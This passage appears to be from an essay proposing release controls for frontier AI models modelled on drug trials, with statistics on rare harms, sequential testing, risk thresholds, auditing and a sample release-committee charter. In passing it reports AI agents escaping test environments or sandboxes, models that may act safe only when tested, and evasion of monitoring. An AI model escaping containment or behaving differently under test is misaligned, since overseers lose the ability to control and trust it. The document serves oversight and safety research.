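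Randomised rollouts still miss some harms. The victim of a fraud may never have used the model, so a comparison of users would not include the loss. Someone determined to misuse the new model can open accounts until one of them has access. These trials are better at measuring a model's effects on ordinary users than its misuse by attackers.

### The worst harms are rare

Suppose 1,000 people test a model without a serious incident. If the true rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.3%. The test shows only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the 95% upper confidence limit after n tests with no incident is about 3/n.

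| Testers, with no incident | Highest plausible rate | Incidents at that rate among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 30 |

Monitoring a release has a further difficulty, because some incidents would have happened with the old model too. To detect a change from a rate p₁ to a rate p₂, with 80% power and the usual cut-off, each arm needs this many users:

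(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If the new model doubles the rate of some harm, the formula gives these numbers:

| Rate with the old model | Users needed in each arm | Extra cases among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,300 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 23.5 million | 100 |

AI developers can run much larger trials than drug companies. Moderna's vaccine trial was huge by medical standards, with 30,420 volunteers. A chatbot with 100 million users could put 235,000 people in each arm by giving the new model to fewer than one user in 400. A stopping boundary could therefore catch flattery, false medical statements, insecure computer code and perhaps conversations that make a mental health crisis worse. But the developer has to find the cases. If it finds only one in ten, the observed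 rate is ten times lower, and the trial needs ten times as many users.

Stopping boundaries offer little protection against the harms that worry governments most. A trial would need nearly half of those 100 million users to test for a harm that affects one user in a million. A single successful attack with a biological weapon would be a disaster before any count reached a boundary, as would a model breaking out of the developer's systems or helping someone damage a power grid. Developers have to look for these dangers before release, and the last could arise during internal use.

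The physician's essay *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* applies the rule of three to tests of whether a model gives dangerous help. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 well-funded groups could get such help, a developer would need about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures. At roughly $1 million each, these would cost $3 billion, a hundred times as much as a Phase III trial by the essay's estimate. Attempts by amateurs are much cheaper. Players of Gandalf, an online game in which people try to trick an AI system past its defences, have logged more than a million sessions.

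The calculation treats the attempts as independent, but attackers learn from one another. Once somebody publishes a jailbreak, the success rate can jump for everyone who reads about it. A randomised trial with 60 novices in each group tests only whether the model helps at all, and any large developer can afford one.

### Models change, and some can recognise a test

An approved drug stays the same chemical for decades, and a company that modifies it normally has to run new studies. Anthropic, by contrast, replaced Fable 5 after twelve weeks. A business that builds a product on another company's model may not notice when that model changes. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, warns that a supplier's update can alter how such a product behaves even when its own code stays the same.

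A developer can test every version, with the previous one as the control group. But each test has some chance of passing a bad model, so the risk of passing at least one grows over many updates, as the risk of a false positive grows when a drug sponsor measures many outcomes.

Researchers have begun to divide a fixed allowance for error across successive release decisions, much as trial statisticians do. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes a method for AI programs that analyse data, for example to decide whether a company should launch a product. The method freezes each proposed version of the program and tests it on new simulated data with no real effect. This caps the chance of ever deploying a version that raises too many false alarms, even when the program writes its own updates. The guarantee covers only errors that researchers can simulate,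 which excludes most kinds of misuse.

Under a simple version of the budget, a developer might accept a 5% total chance of ever passing a model that breaks its security limits in at least one session in 10,000. It allows half of that 5% for the first version, half of what is left for the second, and so on. The first version then has to get through about 37,000 sessions without a breach, and each later version needs about 7,000 more than the one before, so the tenth needs about 99,000. That is manageable for a company whose staff and AI agents run many sessions a day.

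The developer does not have to wait for a fixed number of tests. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) uses Pocock's boundary to end an evaluation as soon as the results are clear. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) lists other methods that stay valid when results are monitored continuously, and notes that nobody had yet applied them to the evidence used in AI governance.

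A harder problem is that some models can detect when someone is testing them. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, warned that future systems might only pretend to be safe during tests. Drugs don't pose this problem, but patients can behave differently because they are in a trial, which is one reason for blinding them. Testers can do something similar with a model by making the test look like ordinary work. OpenAI did something close to this when it replayed real staff sessions to check its new monitor. Data from a randomised rollout are better still, because the users are real.

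Neither remedy is complete. The rule of three assumes that future use will resemble the test sessions. If a model would misbehave only when it had access to something valuable that no tester had offered it, 100,000 sessions without a breach would be very little evidence of how it would behave after release.

### A pause may help less careful rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic gave this reason when it withdrew its promise to hold back unsafe models. OpenAI makes a similar complaint. In September it halted work on its strongest models after an AI agent escaped from a test environment, and it says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

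Drug companies put up with years of trials partly because their rivals face the same regulator. Patents also stop other companies from selling the same drug. An AI developer has no such protection and can lose its lead if it delays a release by a few months. This counts heavily against any plan that would make one company wait a long time alone.

It is a much weaker argument against a short review or a stopping boundary. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone 13 days after announcing its delay. A randomised rollout to a small share of users could give first results in days, and the company would lose further time only if the results were bad. Withdrawing a harmful model early may even benefit the company, because it could avoid a more public withdrawal like that of OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which had already reached all its users.

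For longer delays, only a rule that applies to every developer can meet the objection. National rules would not cover foreign rivals, but they would cover the American companies that mostly compete with one another. Several of the proposals below are attempts at such a rule.

### Approval before release

The most ambitious proposal is to license powerful AI models as FDA licenses drugs. In 2024 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, published a report on what AI regulators could learn from FDA. One lesson was that companies give the agency good evidence because they cannot sell a drug without it.

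Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, examined the idea the same year with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?*. They defined approval regulation as a licence that depends on a minimum set of experiments, and found several ways it would fit AI poorly if regulators simply copied it. A drug is a definite product, whereas a model changes and gets built into other products. Nobody knows the full range of harms to test for, and the harms can reach people who never used the model. Many companies also take part in building and distributing an AI system. Carpenter and Ezell thought better testing methods and experience with lighter rules could solve some of these problems over time.

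*Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable and argues that governments should seriously consider approval for the most advanced models, though not as a first step. It describes three of its recommendations as urgent and says four more should be well under way before a regulator begins to approve models. It also notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024.

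The approval process for those devices suggests a way to define the product. FDA approves a device for a stated purpose, such as finding tumours in scans, and the manufacturer has to show that it works for that purpose. A regulator could likewise approve a general model for certain users and uses, and require new evidence before the developer expanded either. Anthropic already follows this pattern by offering Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners. In the essay, the physician proposes the same approach and accepts that people would have to wait longer for useful applications.

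In the United States, requiring regulatory approval would need an act of Congress, and President Trump's order of June 2026 expressly creates no licence. The case for approval is strongest for irreversible harms, because a regulator can do little about them afterwards, and weaker for ordinary harms that a developer can reverse by restoring the old model.

### Limits on risk

Regulators in other industries often set a limit on the risk itself. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between such limits, many industries require the operator to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

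*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers such limits for AI. A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, it might require that a model not raise the chance of a certain kind of attack by more than a set number of percentage points. The best argument for risk thresholds is the same as for pre-specified endpoints in clinical trials. A company that has already set its limit will find it harder to argue later that a higher risk is acceptable.

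The main argument against fixed limits is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. By the rule of three, confirming the aviation limit directly would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the known failure rates of parts. AI models have no parts with known failure rates, so estimates of their risk rest largely on expert judgment. Koessler and her colleagues also warn that a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

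They therefore recommend that a company or regulator first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which abilities would push the risk above that level, and base decisions mainly on those abilities. They would prefer regulators to set the risk limits because regulators have the most legitimacy to do so. This is a sensible compromise. The UK's middle band also handles borderline results better than Anthropic's weapons threshold, because the operator knows beforehand what it must do when a risk falls between the two limits.

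### Outside boards and registered tests

Some companies have already tried outside advisory boards, with mixed results. Schuett and his co-authors describe two that collapsed. Google closed its board a week after announcing it because of protests over some members. At Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, nine of the 11 advisory board members resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

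Meta's Oversight Board has lasted longer. Meta funds it through a trust, and the board can overrule the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. In 2023 it was the only board of this kind whose decisions were binding. Schuett and colleagues explain that a company can give an external board such power by contract, though the company's worst legal penalty for breaking the contract is liability for the breach. They think binding boards would probably be more effective but expect most companies to refuse them. A decision about whether to take down a post also costs a company much less than holding back a model.

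A less contested reform would be to register tests in advance. Before staff ran the final tests, the developer would send an outside registry the list of tasks, the number of attempts, the pass mark and the planned analysis. Drug sponsors register their endpoints this way on ClinicalTrials.gov, but according to the physician's essay, AI has no standard equivalent. The frameworks described by the Frontier Model Forum already name intolerable abilities beforehand, but as with Mythos 5, naming an ability without setting a pass mark leaves much to judgment afterwards.

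Developers can fairly object to publishing a test, because it can end up in a model's training data or give attackers ideas. They could instead register a cryptographic fingerprint of the test, a short code calculated from the document that reveals nothing about its content but would change if anybody altered a word. After the release, a reviewer with access to the test could check that it matched the code.

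The pass marks should refer to what people can do with the model. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has a scale on which each extra point always means the same amount of improvement. A ten-point rise on a benchmark may therefore be trivial or alarming. A rise in the share of novices who complete a dangerous task is easier to interpret.

### Who pays the auditor?

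Under the White House accord of September 2026, developers promise to use outside auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define the auditors' qualifications, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could keep the promise with a thorough audit and another with a superficial check. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the gap is real. She gives the example of an auditor who helped to design the safeguards under review, which is a familiar problem in accounting.

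Access to evidence matters as much as payment. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic when it examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Even so, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and describe the important ones in general terms. This is better than no disclosure, but readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself considered open to several interpretations.

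Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. The evaluators would check safety practices and report incidents.

Drug sponsors pay their monitoring committees too, so payment by the company does not by itself make a review unreliable. The danger is that the company can reward a lenient reviewer with more work. Meta's trust reduces this risk by separating the money from any single decision. Drug companies have paid the FDA to review their applications since 1992, and they owe the fee whether or not the drug is approved. AI developers could pay a similar levy into a common fund that assigned the auditors, so that no developer chose its own.

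### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed an industry-wide limit on how capable AI models can become. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was the first to call for one (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman set out two principles: limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people should loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer should have to show adequate safeguards before it passes each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

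OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text; lower is better. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next word. The loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the word that came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model is about as unsure as someone choosing between four equally likely words.

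Perplexity is an attractive measure because it is a single number that a developer can measure before the later stages of training. But the proposal lacks most of what makes a stopping boundary work. According to Constantin, OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, which OpenAI offered as a starting point, but it fairly describes what the post would require of anyone today.

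Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He also listed three drawbacks, which the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) describes with figures.

The most serious drawback is that loss reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Much recent progress has come from a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on a combined measure of ability and GPT-4o scored 127. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, because GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, even though it scored only 137 to o3's 149.

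This example shows a more serious problem than the one Lewis raised about scales. A limit can work on a scale with uneven steps if a higher reading always means a more capable model, but Kaplan's figures show that loss does not meet even that condition. Like cholesterol in the torcetrapib trial, loss is an indirect measure that can mislead.

Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies would respond. A developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. It could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to give a model aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

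Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise wants more attention to what share of model-building work AI now does, and to whether monitoring is improving. Extra measures would make evasion harder but not impossible, because a company can also test a model half-heartedly and report a low score. Whichever measures the companies choose, someone outside them would have to do the measuring.

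### A sample charter

A charter for a release committee could combine these ideas with the rules of a DMC. The sample below would cover one developer's most capable models:

- The committee has seven members, who are experts in biological weapons, computer security, AI testing, statistics, mental health and law, plus one member of the public.
- A panel with a majority from outside the company picks the first members, and they choose their successors. Members serve for three years and own no shares in any AI developer. They can lose their seats for breaking the charter but not for their recommendations.
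- The company pays three years of costs into an independent trust before the committee starts work.
- An independent statistician receives the data directly from the company's systems. Members see all the evidence without redactions.
- The managers in charge of the release do not see the comparison between arms until the committee has met. Security staff see individual incidents immediately.
- Any two members can call a meeting at 24 hours' notice, and four members are enough to make a recommendation.

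The committee would apply one numerical boundary at each release stage. The last two columns give the approximate chances that a safe model and a dangerous model would each pass.

| Stage | Boundary | Safe model passes | Dangerous model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | No confirmed security breach by the model in 30,000 monitored sessions | 97%, if the rate is 1 in a million | 5%, if the rate is 1 in 10,000 |
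| Limited release | A trial with 60 novices in each group rules out, with 95% confidence, a 20-point rise in success at a dangerous task | 97%, if the model gives no help | 6%, if success rises from 10% to 30% |
| General release | In a randomised rollout with 300,000 users in each arm, z for serious incidents stays below 2.41 at all five looks | 97.5%, if the rate is unchanged | 19%, if the rate doubles from 1 in 10,000 |

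A breach in the first stage means the model got past a security control without permission. The incident in which an OpenAI model found a hole in its sandbox and posted results on GitHub would have counted as one. After a breach, the developer fixes the cause and restarts the count from zero. Each restart adds 7,000 sessions to the requirement, because repeated attempts would otherwise give a dangerous model more chances to pass. A model with a breach rate of 1 in 10,000 then has less than a 10% total chance of passing, however often the developer tries.

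The boundary for limited release puts the burden of proof on the developer. A small or careless trial fails because it cannot rule out a large rise in success. An ordinary significance test would pass the model if the trial found no clear difference, and a very small trial almost never finds one. The drawback is that a model with a moderate effect, raising success from 10% to 20%, would pass only about 45% of the time. The novices would attempt harmless versions of the steps, and testers would encourage them to try to get round the safeguards.

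General release starts with 60,000 users on the new model and 60,000 on the old one, and the committee compares the two groups each time another 60,000 users have joined each. Reviewers who do not know which model a person used decide what counts as a serious incident. If the old model had six incidents at the first look, about 18 on the new one would cross the boundary. At the last look, if the old model had 30, it would take about 52. The developer restores the old model automatically when the boundary is crossed. A model that doubles the rate of harm would cause about 30 extra incidents among the 300,000 people who tried it, compared with 10,000 if all 100 million users had received it at once. One in five such models would still not cross the boundary, so monitoring has to continue after the rollout ends.

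These figures assume that incidents are independent and that the developer detects them all. A real committee would have to check both assumptions and would probably want different numbers for different models. It would also have to use judgment about harms that have no preset stopping boundary, as DMCs do.

On most questions the committee would advise, but if it recommended a stop, the company would have to pause the stage for 14 days. After that, only the company's board could overrule the committee, by a majority at least as large as the committee's own. A permanent veto would be stronger, but few companies would sign a contract granting one, and if a company broke it, a court might only award damages after the model was public. In drug trials, FDA holds the firm veto. The charter would therefore require the company to send any recommendation to stop to the relevant government agencies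 the day it receives it, so that an agency with the power to act could do so during the pause.

The company would publish the charter and the boundaries before internal use began, with fingerprints in place of any secret tests. It would publish each of the committee's recommendations within a week of making its own decision, along with its reasons if it disagreed. The minutes would follow a year later, after the committee had removed details that could help an attacker. The committee could announce at any time, without permission, that the company had withheld evidence.
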